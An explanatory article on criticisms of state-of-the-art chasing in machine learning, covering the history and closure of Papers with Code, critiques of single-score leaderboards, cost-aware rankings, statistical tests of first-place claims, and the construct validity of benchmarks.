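# Criticisms of state-of-the-art chasing on machine learning leaderboards, and the part played by Papers with Code

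## Leaderboards and how Papers with Code built them

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn to do a task from examples. Researchers usually show that a new method works by running it on a shared test and comparing its score with those in earlier papers. A method that beats them all sets a new state of the art, or SOTA. Since the 1990s, some researchers have objected to how much the field values these records. They argue that chasing records rewards small gains in score over understanding, that people draw conclusions the scores don't support, and that tests become less informative the more they are used. From 2018 to 2025, the website Papers with Code gathered thousands of rankings of methods by score in one place, where anyone could look up the best result on a given task. Some critics held the site partly responsible for the pursuit of records, while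 others used its data to study the practice.

### The parts of a leaderboard

A benchmark is a dataset together with a metric, a rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a well-known dataset for image classification. Researchers train a model on one part of a dataset and score it on a separate part, the test set, which they keep out of training. A common metric for ImageNet is top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which the model's first guess is the right label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. A leaderboard ranks models by their score on one benchmark, and the model in first place is called the state of the art.

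The team behind Papers with Code treated a result as four items: a task, a dataset, the name of a metric and the score. Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020), in *AxCell*, a paper by that team and outside collaborators, illustrate the format with EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers from 2019:

| Task | Dataset | Metric | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy | EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% |
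| Image classification | ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy | EfficientNet-B7 | 97.1% |
| Image classification | Stanford Cars | Accuracy | EfficientNet | 94.7% |

These rows belong on three different leaderboards, because changing either the dataset or the metric makes a new benchmark. The four items leave out a lot, including how much computing power the model needed, how many times its authors trained it, and how much the score varied between training runs.

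### What the critics mean by SOTA-chasing

The computational linguists Kenneth Church and Valia Kordoni, who gave the complaint its fullest statement in 2022, define SOTA-chasing as the writing of papers that announce record scores but "contribute little of lasting value to the literature". By this definition, a paper that reports a record is SOTA-chasing only if it also lacks lasting value, which is a matter of judgement. A leaderboard can't show which of its entries are SOTA-chasing, because it lists a paper with a new idea in the same way as a paper with a lucky setting, so counting records isn't enough to measure the problem.

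Church and Kordoni credit an emphasis on scores with once rescuing the field, and they do not object to evaluation itself. Government money for speech recognition and machine translation dried up after scathing reviews in the 1960s and returned in the mid-1980s. They attribute much of that return to Charles Wayne, a programme manager in US government agencies who insisted on tests that let funders see progress from year to year. Those tests served long-term goals that a few senior people had set. Church and Kordoni think that this leadership has since gone. Users' clicks now shape the agenda, through sites such as Papers with Code and lists of the most downloaded models, and more of those users are students than established researchers. Students need projects that will get through the next round of conference reviews, and a table of scores to beat gives them many to choose from.

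Church and Kordoni also suspect that peer review encourages state-of-the-art chasing, a complaint they take up from the researcher Anna Rogers. Her essay on the subject opens with a three-line review from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. The reviewer gave as the paper's main weakness that its results did not beat the state of the art. Rogers attributes such reviews to laziness, overload and a glorification of benchmarks. Church and Kordoni would rather blame the way conferences match papers to reviewers. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences in the field, had handed much of the matching to software, had dropped the subject areas whose chairs used to do it, and had begun to require all authors, including students, to review. An author who can't count on an expert reviewer needs an argument that will persuade any reviewer, such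 as a higher score than previous papers.

The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly personal experience. Church and Kordoni describe conflicts of interest they encountered and compare conference timetables. They do not compare papers reviewed by experts with papers reviewed by non-experts, which they would need to do to show that poor matching of reviewers to papers produces SOTA-chasing. They call their two explanations possible root causes, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

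They also describe a use of scores that they prefer. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of text search at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes participants sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results. One TREC overview grouped the competing systems by type and found that those with large neural language models did best, followed by other neural networks and then traditional methods. The overview used the same kind of data as a leaderboard to compare methods, and which system won hardly mattered to that comparison.

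### From a paper to a place in the table

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started Papers with Code in 2018, and Facebook (now Meta) bought it in December 2019. Coursera, citing a blog post by Stojnic, puts the site's early size at more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards and 1,000 tasks, all under a licence that let others reuse the data. In *Measurement in AI Policy*, Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) summarise a talk by Stojnic and report that by September 2020 the site had grown to more than 120,000 papers, 23,000 of them with code, and more than 2,500 leaderboards.

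Papers with Code used software to collect new papers and public code repositories and link the two, so a reader could go from a paper's page to a program that implemented its method. According to the 2020 figures, about one paper in five had such a link.

The next step was to extract the results from the paper. Volunteers could read its tables and type in the four items for each score, but Kardas and colleagues call this kind of work "laborious and error-prone" and say it led people to omit some results and misreport others. There were also too many papers to read. Kardas and colleagues count over 33,000 machine learning papers in 2019 on arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication, with growth of around 50 percent a year since 2015. With AxCell, they tried to automate part of the reading.

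The program works on a paper's LaTeX source, the typesetting file behind the PDF, because the source keeps the rows and columns of a table intact. It first sorts the tables. Some set the new method against earlier ones, some compare variants of the new method, and the rest are irrelevant. Within a relevant table it labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, somebody else's model, or something else. Then it takes each number and gathers evidence about it from the same row and column, the caption, the passages that mention the table, the abstract and the paper as a whole. From this evidence $E$, made up of pieces $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, it estimates how likely the number is to belong on each leaderboard $k$ that the site already has:

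$$P(y_k \mid E) \propto P(y_k)\prod_j P(e_j \mid y_k)$$

Here $y_k$ means "this number belongs on leaderboard $k$". A word counts for less the more datasets or metrics it could refer to, so the name of one particular dataset in a caption is stronger evidence than a word that half the datasets share. Finally, the program discards results for other people's models and keeps only the paper's best result for each leaderboard.

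That last rule makes sense for a table of records, but it meant that where AxCell extracted the results, the site received each paper's best result rather than its typical one. The team listed extracting all results as future work.

AxCell was not accurate enough to run unattended. When the team tested it on results that human annotators had entered through the site's interface, 37.4 percent of the complete records it proposed were right, and it found 23.2 percent of the records it should have found. It did much better as an assistant. In the working version, a person pointed to a cell and the software listed the five leaderboards that fitted best. With hand-made lists of search terms and tables that people had already labelled correctly, the right leaderboard was among the five for 85 percent of results in speech recognition and 97 percent in semantic segmentation, the task of assigning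 every pixel of an image to a category. The summary of Stojnic's talk describes the leaderboards both as automatically imported and as manually annotated with some automation. The second description is more credible, given AxCell's error rates.

After a result was entered, the site added it to the table for its benchmark and re-ranked the models. A score above the previous best became the new state of the art.

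The site did not run the models itself at any point in this process. Its leaderboards collected the scores that authors reported for their own work. A link to code let readers try to reproduce a score, but did not show that anyone had done so. The team knew about this gap, and in 2019 it launched a companion service, sotabench, which ran models from public code repositories against standard test sets on its own machines to measure their scores directly. Developers had to add a script to their repository to take part. Sotabench never replaced the main leaderboards, which continued to take scores from papers.

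### How far the tables could be trusted

Two entries on the same leaderboard could both be correct and still be a poor comparison. Mishra and colleagues report that at a workshop in October 2019, Stojnic and two other speakers who tracked the research literature noted that models differ in their data sources, in their pretraining (a first round of training on general data) and in how their makers preprocess and postprocess the data. These differences make it hard to compare models even when each paper reports an improvement on the same benchmark, and a ranking by score doesn't separate their effects from that of the model itself.

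Sometimes the data itself differs between papers. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, give the example of Iris, a small table of flower measurements that researchers have used for decades to test classifiers. Several versions were in circulation for years before anyone noticed. In one of them the ninetieth flower has a petal length of 5 instead of 4. Scores on Iris from different papers are therefore not necessarily comparable, and readers could not discover this from a leaderboard that lists the dataset only by name. Papers with Code did not create this problem, but its leaderboards have it too, because they merge results from thousands of papers under shared names.

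Church and Kordoni thought that Papers with Code covered machine learning better than speech, medicine, law or web search, hardly included TREC and other evaluation series, and probably missed much of the work in Asia. They based this partly on a study of dataset use by Bernard Koch and colleagues, which relied on the site's data. That study's list of the institutions behind the most-used datasets omitted the US National Library of Medicine and the Linguistic Data Consortium, both major suppliers of data for language research. Several of these points are impressions, which Church and Kordoni mark with "probably".

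Their larger fear was that people would come to define the field by what the site showed. They noticed that the programme of a major 2021 conference sent readers to a search engine that suggested popular datasets and models as topics, whereas older programmes had listed textbook-style areas of study. If students learn what computational linguistics is from a list of benchmarks, work without a benchmark seems to fall outside the subject. But the search engine belonged to the conference, not Papers with Code, which suggests that the shift in outlook was not confined to one site.

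Without a public leaderboard, authors choose which earlier results to compare their work with, and a weak choice can easily make a new model look good, whether or not anyone intends it. Kardas and colleagues cite a check of ten language-modelling papers submitted to a single 2018 conference. The papers measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and the best earlier result used for comparison varied by more than 50 points from paper to paper. A public leaderboard makes it harder to choose a weak comparison, and critics of SOTA-chasing seldom give it credit for that.

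The site also catalogued datasets and linked them to the papers that introduced them. Longjohn and colleagues reproduce the site's page for Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that its creators withdrew over offensive content. The page carries a warning against using the dataset. Many datasets have no such notice anywhere, and people continue to use them.

### Cause, amplifier or archive

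Researchers were criticizing SOTA-chasing before Papers with Code opened in 2018, which suggests that the site did not cause it. In 1995 Lorenza Saitta, a machine learning researcher, complained that shared datasets let people publish dull papers about small variations on existing algorithms. Kiri Wagstaff argued in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) that the field's attachment to benchmark datasets and abstract metrics had cut it off from the problems it was supposed to help solve.

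It could still have strengthened an existing habit. A public table lets a student find the number to beat within a minute, and lets a reviewer see as quickly that a paper has failed to beat it. Rankings of this kind also reached people outside research. The workshop where Stojnic spoke was organized by the AI Index, a Stanford project that reports on AI to policymakers, journalists and others. Most of the technical measures in the AI Index (2021) show the best system at each date on a fixed benchmark, as a leaderboard's history of records does.

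No study appears to have isolated how much the site added to state-of-the-art chasing, and one would be hard to do. Researchers could compare work on a task before and after its leaderboard appeared. But volunteers had most reason to build leaderboards for tasks that were already attracting many researchers, so a rise in record-setting papers afterwards might have happened anyway. The site's sudden end in 2025 offers another chance to measure its effect, since it removed the tables for every task at once, though by then other leaderboards had taken over part of its role. Until somebody does this work, calling the site an "amplifier" is only a reasonable guess.

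The site's role as a source of evidence is much better documented. Koch and colleagues used its records to study how research concentrates on a few datasets, and Kathrin Blagec and colleagues used them to count which metrics papers report. Both kinds of study would have been impractical if the researchers had had to read thousands of papers by hand. But the site's records have gaps, so the findings describe only the results that volunteers and their software entered, not the whole field.

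### Closure and revival

Meta closed the site in July 2025 without warning its users. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* dates the closure to 24 or 25 July. CodeSOTA offers a replacement service and so has an interest in the story, but users' reports from the time agree to within a day or two. On 26 July, old bookmarks led to GitHub, the code-hosting site, where copies of the data remain. The address later led to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) notes that this page had no leaderboards.

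Papers with Code seems to have been neglected before it closed. A commenter on the forum Hacker News who claimed to have handled the purchase for Facebook and managed the team afterwards wrote that the company had "let the original community resource rot". The commenter added that younger researchers could hardly imagine how inefficient the work had been before the site existed.

That discussion was about a revival of Papers with Code, which Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, launched in May 2026 under almost the same web address. AI agents now read the papers and build the leaderboards, and at first Rogge alone checked the results. The new leaderboards started with prominent papers that Rogge already knew to be state of the art. A week after the launch, the site held about 3,000 results, according to Rogge (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*.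 That is about as many as the 2,802 on which the old team had tested AxCell.

In the week after the launch, Rogge also let leaderboards show several metrics. The speech recognition table now shows processing speed next to the error rate, and the object detection table shows frames per second next to accuracy. The site still collects the scores that authors report, as the old one did, but uses agents that read papers better than the earlier tools. The launch posts include no error rate for these agents. The site was running and adding features in August 2026, when Rogge (2026) described its new search engine in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search*. People can use the engine through the website, and AI agents can query it from the command line. Finding the state of the art is still one of the site's stated goals.

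## What ranking by one score rewards and what first place proves

People who choose a model for a product usually care about its price, speed and reliability as well as its accuracy, but most leaderboards rank by a single score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, describe this mismatch using the microeconomic idea of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good. They treat both the leaderboard and the practitioner who uses language models as consumers of models. They admit that calling a leaderboard a consumer is unorthodox, but its ranking amounts to a full list of preferences, which they can compare with the preferences of real users.

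### A reward for rank alone

The leaderboard's utility depends on a model's rank and nothing else. A practitioner's utility depends on several properties at once:

$$U_{\text{leaderboard}} = g(\text{rank}), \qquad U_{\text{practitioner}} = h(\text{accuracy}, \text{efficiency}, \text{robustness}, \text{fairness})$$

Nobody knows the exact shape of $g$ or $h$, and $h$ differs from person to person. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume only that a better rank never lowers $g$, and that an improvement in one property never lowers $h$ if the others stay the same. These two assumptions are enough to imply three gaps between the two consumers.

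A gain in accuracy raises the leaderboard's utility only when the model overtakes another one, but a practitioner can benefit from any gain, however small.

$g$ doesn't include the cost of running the model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, set records on several tasks, but it was so large that researchers couldn't fully reproduce it, and OpenAI restricted access to its online service. Such a model can rank first even though it has no value to people who can't use it.

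The ranking also leaves out robustness and fairness, because it depends only on the answers to the test set. Two models with equal scores tie, even if one fails on misspelled text or makes more mistakes about women than about men.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give an example with three models on one task. A simple program that counts short word sequences scores 78 percent, an older kind of neural network scores 81 percent, and a large model based on Google's BERT holds the record with 92 percent. Many users would welcome a light model that scored about 85 percent, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say few people will build one because the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to.

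The light model would take second place, so by their own definition it would earn some credit, but no more than a huge model with 91 percent would. The example is fully convincing only if nearly all the credit goes to first place, as is roughly the case for an author whose reviewers insist on a new record.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also concede that people built smaller, faster models even though rankings did not reward them. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, is 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster and keeps 97 percent of the original's measured language understanding. Lower running costs were reason enough to make it. It is still plausible that more such models would exist if rankings rewarded them, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky do not estimate how many.

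### Stopping at the record

Researchers also have a reason to stop improving a method once it beats the record, if going further brings little extra reward. Ryan Greenblatt argues this in a forum post, *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*. The best score on ImageNet had risen along a fairly smooth curve for about seven years, yet Greenblatt could list only about ten important advances behind it. Growing computing power explains part of the smoothness. Greenblatt attributes another part to teams that improve a new method until it beats the record and then publish. A large advance then first appears as a small improvement, and the rest of the gain appears in later papers.

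Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. It was a relatively large advance, since removing it from later models would have made them much worse even after retuning. But the paper that introduced it lowered the record top-5 error on ImageNet only from 4.94 to 4.82 percent.

The details in that paper, *Batch Normalization* (2015), suggest another reason for the small step. The 4.94 percent belonged to a rival team, whose paper dates from the same month. The new network was based on a different system, GoogLeNet, which had an error of 6.67 percent on the validation images, a separate set for checking models during development. The new system reached 4.9 percent on those images, about a quarter fewer errors. The best of the other rivals in the comparison had an error of 5.98 percent, so without the 4.94 percent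 result the same work would have improved the record by about a percentage point. The paper does not show that the team stopped because it was ahead.

Batch normalisation also let a network reach its predecessor's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps, which a ranking by accuracy doesn't measure. The example shows that the size of a record can be a poor guide to the size of an advance, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers hold back.

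One could check whether new records bunch just above old ones, but they would also bunch if several teams were improving at a similar pace.

Greenblatt thinks the argument is likely right but says that the post isn't thorough. Greenblatt concludes only that smooth benchmark curves are a poor reason to expect smooth progress in a future where investment is high and incentives differ. One commenter replied that many people will still be chasing tiny improvements then, which would keep the curve smooth. Another pointed out that percentage scores have little room to improve near the top. On ImageNet, for example, no method could have cut an error of 4.94 percent by more than 4.94 points.

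### Costs next to scores

Because no single ranking suits everyone, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures such as training time, model size, speed and energy use, and to let users re-rank the models by weighting these figures themselves. Users could also filter out any model above a certain size.

One of their own examples suggests that publishing the figures may not change much. The leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, already listed model size but didn't use it in the ranking. Most of its entries were still large models with more than 85 percent accuracy.

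*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) put the whole remedy into practice at Facebook. Unlike Papers with Code, Dynaboard ran the submitted models itself on identical hardware, so it could measure their memory use and speed. To measure fairness, it swapped names and gendered words in the test questions and checked whether the model's answers stayed the same. To measure robustness, it ran the same check after introducing typing errors and paraphrases.

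Dynaboard then had to add up gigabytes, seconds and percentages. Ma and colleagues did this with an exchange rate for each metric $M$. They sort the models by performance, compare each model $x_i$ with the next one down, and work out how much $M$ changes for each point of performance. The average of these ratios is the rate, and the total is the model's Dynascore:

$$\text{rate}(M) = \operatorname{mean}_i \left|\frac{M(x_i)-M(x_{i+1})}{\text{perf}(x_i)-\text{perf}(x_{i+1})}\right|, \qquad \text{Dynascore}(x) = \sum_M w_M\,\frac{M(x)}{\text{rate}(M)}$$

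If the rate is half a gigabyte per point, each gigabyte of memory saved counts as two points of accuracy. By default, performance gets half of the total weight and the other metrics share the rest equally. Users can adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

With the default weights, Dynaboard's rankings hardly differ from rankings by performance alone. DeBERTa, a large language model of the time, had both the best performance and the best Dynascore on all four tasks. Only two pairs of adjacent models swap places across the four tables. In one, BERT overtakes T5, another large model, which had performed 0.01 points better. Ma and colleagues attribute T5's drop from its rank on an older benchmark to its memory use and slowness. But T5 also performed worse than its competitor RoBERTa on every task, so a ranking by performance alone would have put it lower too. The extra metrics matter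 mainly to users who set their own weights, such as an engineer who needs a model for a small device.

The Dynascore's exchange rates between metrics reflect the models that people happened to build, not the trade-offs users would accept, and they shift whenever someone adds a model. Ma and colleagues therefore warn against quoting a Dynascore on its own. They also call their fairness metric imperfect, and a program that always gives the most common answer gets the top score of 100 on it.

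More recent leaderboards tend to plot cost against score and let the reader weigh the two. The models worth considering lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) called for evaluations that control for the cost of agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agent evaluations still rarely report costs, and they built a leaderboard that does. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30 percent and its smaller o4-mini scored 27 percent at about a fifth of the cost.

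In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, began to publish the average cost, time and amount of output text per task for every model in its main index. It divides the total for running all the tests by the number of tasks. Three of the June results show how much a ranking by score leaves out:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 |
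| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

In September, Artificial Analysis reported a tie for first place between GPT-6 Astra, at $3.26 per task, and Claude Fable 5.1, at $7.63. A cost chart can also show that few people have reason to buy a particular model. In Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026), for every setting of Terra, some setting of Sol or Luna either scores higher without costing more or matches its score for less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks AI systems on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, also plots cost per task and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

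So the demand for cost figures has had considerable success, at least on these leaderboards. The headline still usually goes to the highest score.

### The metrics behind the ranks

A ranking can't be better than the metric that produces it. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, studied the metrics on Papers with Code, using 32,209 results from 3,867 papers on 2,298 benchmark datasets. The site's annotators had entered metrics under 812 names, 63 of them for the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's hits that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Blagec and colleagues first reduced the list to 187 metrics and gave up on 271 names, such as "All" and "Test".

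Accuracy was the most common metric, used for 38 percent of the datasets. The site recorded only one metric for 77 percent of the datasets. Where that metric was accuracy, the ranking could mislead badly if one answer was much more common than the others. For example, if 95 of 100 medical scans are healthy, a program that calls every scan healthy is 95 percent accurate but never finds a disease. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers within each class, would be $(100 + 0)/2 = 50$ percent. Blagec and colleagues found no dataset on the site that used balanced accuracy. They did not count how many datasets were lopsided enough for this to matter, so the 38 percent does not measure how many rankings were wrong.

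Language tasks have a different problem, because a good translation or summary can take many forms. The group's follow-up, *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance in natural language processing* (2022), found that 61 percent of the language datasets used BLEU. This metric from 2001 counts the word sequences that a model's text shares with a human reference text, so a correct translation that uses different words scores poorly. In 80 percent of cases, BLEU was the only metric used. Researchers had proposed several metrics that agree better with human judges, but some, including BERTScore, didn't appear in the data.

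Blagec and colleagues acknowledge that a paper may have reported five metrics but appear on Papers with Code with only one, so their work is better evidence about the metrics leaderboards show than about those papers report.

### When the leader loses most of the tasks

Even with a sound metric, first place may prove less than readers assume. Many leaderboards average a model's scores over several tasks, so first place shows only that a model has the highest average. In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Oh (2026) argues that "state of the art" also suggests that the model leads by a meaningful margin, that it wins on most tasks, and that its rank doesn't depend on a few of them.

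Oh tests each of these expectations with a standard statistic. Let $A$ be the model with the higher average, $B$ the model it is compared with, $k$ the number of tasks, and $\delta_i$ the lead of $A$ over $B$ on task $i$, which is negative where $B$ does better.

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\bar{\delta}}{s_\delta}, \qquad \text{win rate} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } \delta_i > 0}{k}$$

$$\text{breakdown point} = \frac{\text{fewest tasks whose removal ends } A\text{'s lead}}{k}$$

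The effect size divides the average lead $\bar{\delta}$ by $s_\delta$, the standard deviation of the leads across tasks. A pair fails if its effect size is 0.2 or less, its win rate 0.6 or less, or its breakdown point 0.2 or less. An invented example shows how the three can disagree:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 74 |
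| Model B | 70 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 71.6 |
| Lead of A | 20 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2.4 |

Model A would rank first on a leaderboard. Its effect size is $2.4/9.84$, or about 0.24, which just passes. But it wins only one task of five, so its win rate of 0.2 fails. Its breakdown point of $1/5 = 0.2$ also fails, because without the first task it trails 70 to 72.

Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among up to 20 top models on each. The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39 percent on HELM MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to 75 percent on a benchmark for forecasting time series.

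Oh reports that more than half of the comparisons fail. About 52 percent of all 1,702 pairs do, but on four of the ten leaderboards the rate is below half. The ten are also not fully separate, since three come from one benchmark for tabular data and two use the same forecasting models and datasets with different error measures. These five have a pooled failure rate of about 62 percent, compared with 45 percent for the five that cover language, speech, images and video. On most of the leaderboards that the public hears about, the failure rate is not above half.

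However, many of the pairs compare models such as the third and the seventeenth, while a claim to the state of the art concerns the very top. On HELM MMLU, 53 percent of pairs among the top 10 models fail, compared with 20 percent among the top 60. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since models with close averages tend to have small effect sizes. Adding subjects didn't lower the failure rate, which was 30 percent with 7 subjects and 39 percent with all 57.

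The thresholds make less difference than one might expect. If a model needs to win only more than half of the tasks, the failure rates still range from 35 to 75 percent. (Oh writes at one point that they stay above 50 percent even under the most lenient threshold, which the paper's own figures contradict.)

A more serious objection is that differences between tasks are not measurement noise. The scores in the example could be exact and perfectly repeatable, and Model A would still fail twice, because it is far better at one task and slightly worse at four others. That pattern is a fact about the model, not a sign of weak evidence, and Model A is the better choice for anyone who mostly needs the first task. Oh concedes that the tests can't distinguish a benchmark with varied tasks from an unreliable result, but replies that only the wording of the claim is at issue. "State of the art" suggests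 a general superiority that Model A doesn't have, whatever the reason it failed.

The reply works, but it narrows the paper's claim. A failed test doesn't show that an advance is unreal or that the ranking is wrong. The reply also depends on what readers take "state of the art" to mean, and Oh did not ask any readers. According to the abstract of *Position* on the conference's website, claiming the state of the art "implies robust superiority"; the full paper refers more mildly to implicit assumptions. A reader who takes the phrase to mean "best average so far" isn't misled.

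Oh counted how often the phrase "state-of-the-art" appears in conference abstracts. In 2025 it appeared in 41 percent of abstracts at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and in 20 percent at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Both shares had fallen from 53 and 33 percent in 2021. The count includes every abstract with the phrase, even if the paper only tests other people's state-of-the-art models.

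Oh's remedy requires no new experiments. Authors would write that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" and give the win rate and effect size next to the average. For Model A, they would report that it has the highest average, 74 to 71.6, and wins one of five tasks.

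## Whether benchmark scores measure the abilities they are named for

When a paper reports that a model "ranks first on this benchmark", readers are left to decide what the benchmark measures, and often the name is their main guide. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, is short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. The AGI in ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, stands for artificial general intelligence. Psychologists have a similar problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. An arithmetic test in difficult English has low construct validity because it partly tests reading.

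### The argument from finite tests

In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that no benchmark can measure a general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. It has a room for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The argument runs roughly as follows:

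1. Researchers and companies treat high scores on a few benchmarks as progress towards general abilities, such as understanding language or recognising objects.
2. A score could support that reading only if the test items represented the whole ability, so somebody would have to choose them systematically or from a theory of the ability.
3. Every dataset is finite, and particular people build it in a particular setting from whatever they can get.
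4. A score therefore shows how well a model handles that material and cannot stand for the general ability.

Most of the evidence concerns the third step. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They dropped tasks that had licensing problems or complex formats, and tasks that models already did well on. Of the remaining tasks, two deal with single sentences, two with similarity and paraphrase, and four with whether one sentence follows from another. All are in English, and none explores pragmatics, the way context changes what a speaker means. Excluding tasks that models already did well on also skews the sample, so the average score partly reflects what was hard for models in 2018.

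ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. The categories range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". Of the images that researchers could trace to a country, 45 percent came from the United States and about 1 percent each from China and India. Another group found that searching for images in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings, and even spices.

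People still drew broad conclusions from such tests. In January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

The third step is true of every test, so it isn't enough to support the argument. An opinion poll is finite too, but a thousand voters can represent millions if the pollster draws them at random from a list of voters. The second step matters more, because nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them. A bigger benchmark doesn't solve this, and Raji and colleagues make the same point when they write that adding rooms would not fix the museum. A haphazard set of tasks might still predict performance on other tasks quite well. Whether it does is an empirical question, and their paper does not test it.

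They still approve of benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, such as the speech recognition tests of the 1980s, which people could check against the practical job. For broader abilities they suggest other methods: test items that probe one skill at a time, audits for bias, analysis of the errors a system makes and the groups of people it fails, and ablation (removing a component to see what it contributed). They also suggest measuring energy use, memory and stability. Several of these methods also need finite sets of examples, but the objection does not apply to them because they describe where a system works and fails instead of giving it a single score named for a general ability.

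### A few datasets for many tasks

A field could partly make up for narrow benchmarks by using many of them. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) examined Papers with Code records and found that research was instead concentrating on fewer datasets. They sorted the papers into 133 broad tasks, such as image generation and face recognition, and followed the tasks from 2015 to 2020.

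Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if a task's papers use all its datasets equally often, and 1 if they all use the same one. If papers use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times and the task has $n$ datasets, the coefficient, with a correction for small samples, is

$$G_s = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n\sum_{j}x_j}$$

Suppose a task has four datasets, which papers use 25, 7, 7 and 1 times. The differences between all pairs, counted in both directions, add up to 144, so $G_s = \frac{4}{3}\times\frac{144}{2\times4\times40} = 0.60$. The median $G_s$ across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. In a regression that held the size and age of a task constant, the estimated rise in $G_s$ since 2015 was 0.113. The trend was weaker in language research, where its direction depended on how the regression was specified.

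Many popular datasets were created for a different task from the one they are used for. In more than half of the tasks, these borrowed datasets accounted for at least 57.8 percent of dataset use. The corresponding figure for computer vision tasks was 71.9 percent, while in half of the language tasks, borrowed datasets accounted for less than 27.4 percent. For most tasks, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed, but they used the new ones less. Only 7.49 percent of image generation papers used a dataset developed for image generation.

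Validity is harder to judge when researchers borrow a dataset made for another task. ImageNet's makers designed it for recognising objects, which doesn't establish whether it is suitable for judging generated pictures. But borrowers sometimes add labels to fit the new task, and the Papers with Code data don't distinguish these cases from reuse without changes. Koch and colleagues also point out that some concentration on the same benchmarks is healthy, because researchers need to work with a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good.

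The study also found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. It credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it, so a dataset from several universities counted for only one of them, and a dataset without a paper didn't count at all. Church and Kordoni noticed that the list omits the Linguistic Data Consortium, and this way of assigning credit may be the reason.

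The data had other problems. The site's software linked papers to datasets by searching for names, so a paper could be listed as using a dataset that it only discussed. Koch and colleagues dropped links where the paper and the dataset had no task in common. They also left out 550 dataset papers that had no task label and accounted for about a tenth of all uses. Undoing some of these choices barely changed the results. Coverage was thin before 2015 and better for recent papers, though the missing papers tended to have little influence. The rise in concentration is probably real for the larger tasks on the site, but the data end in 2020, before general-purpose language models became dominant in much of the field.

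### What benchmark makers define and test

A more recent and more direct check for language models, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences. The researchers began with 46,114 papers, narrowed them down by keyword and with a language model, and gave the remaining papers to 29 experts, who answered the same questions about each benchmark.

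The experts found that 78.2 percent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only about two benchmarks in five therefore had a widely accepted definition. Data from existing benchmarks was reused in 42.6 percent, although the experts' recommendations give a figure of 38.2 percent for reuse from benchmarks and human exams combined. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

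A reused test may not measure the ability its name suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on AIME is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

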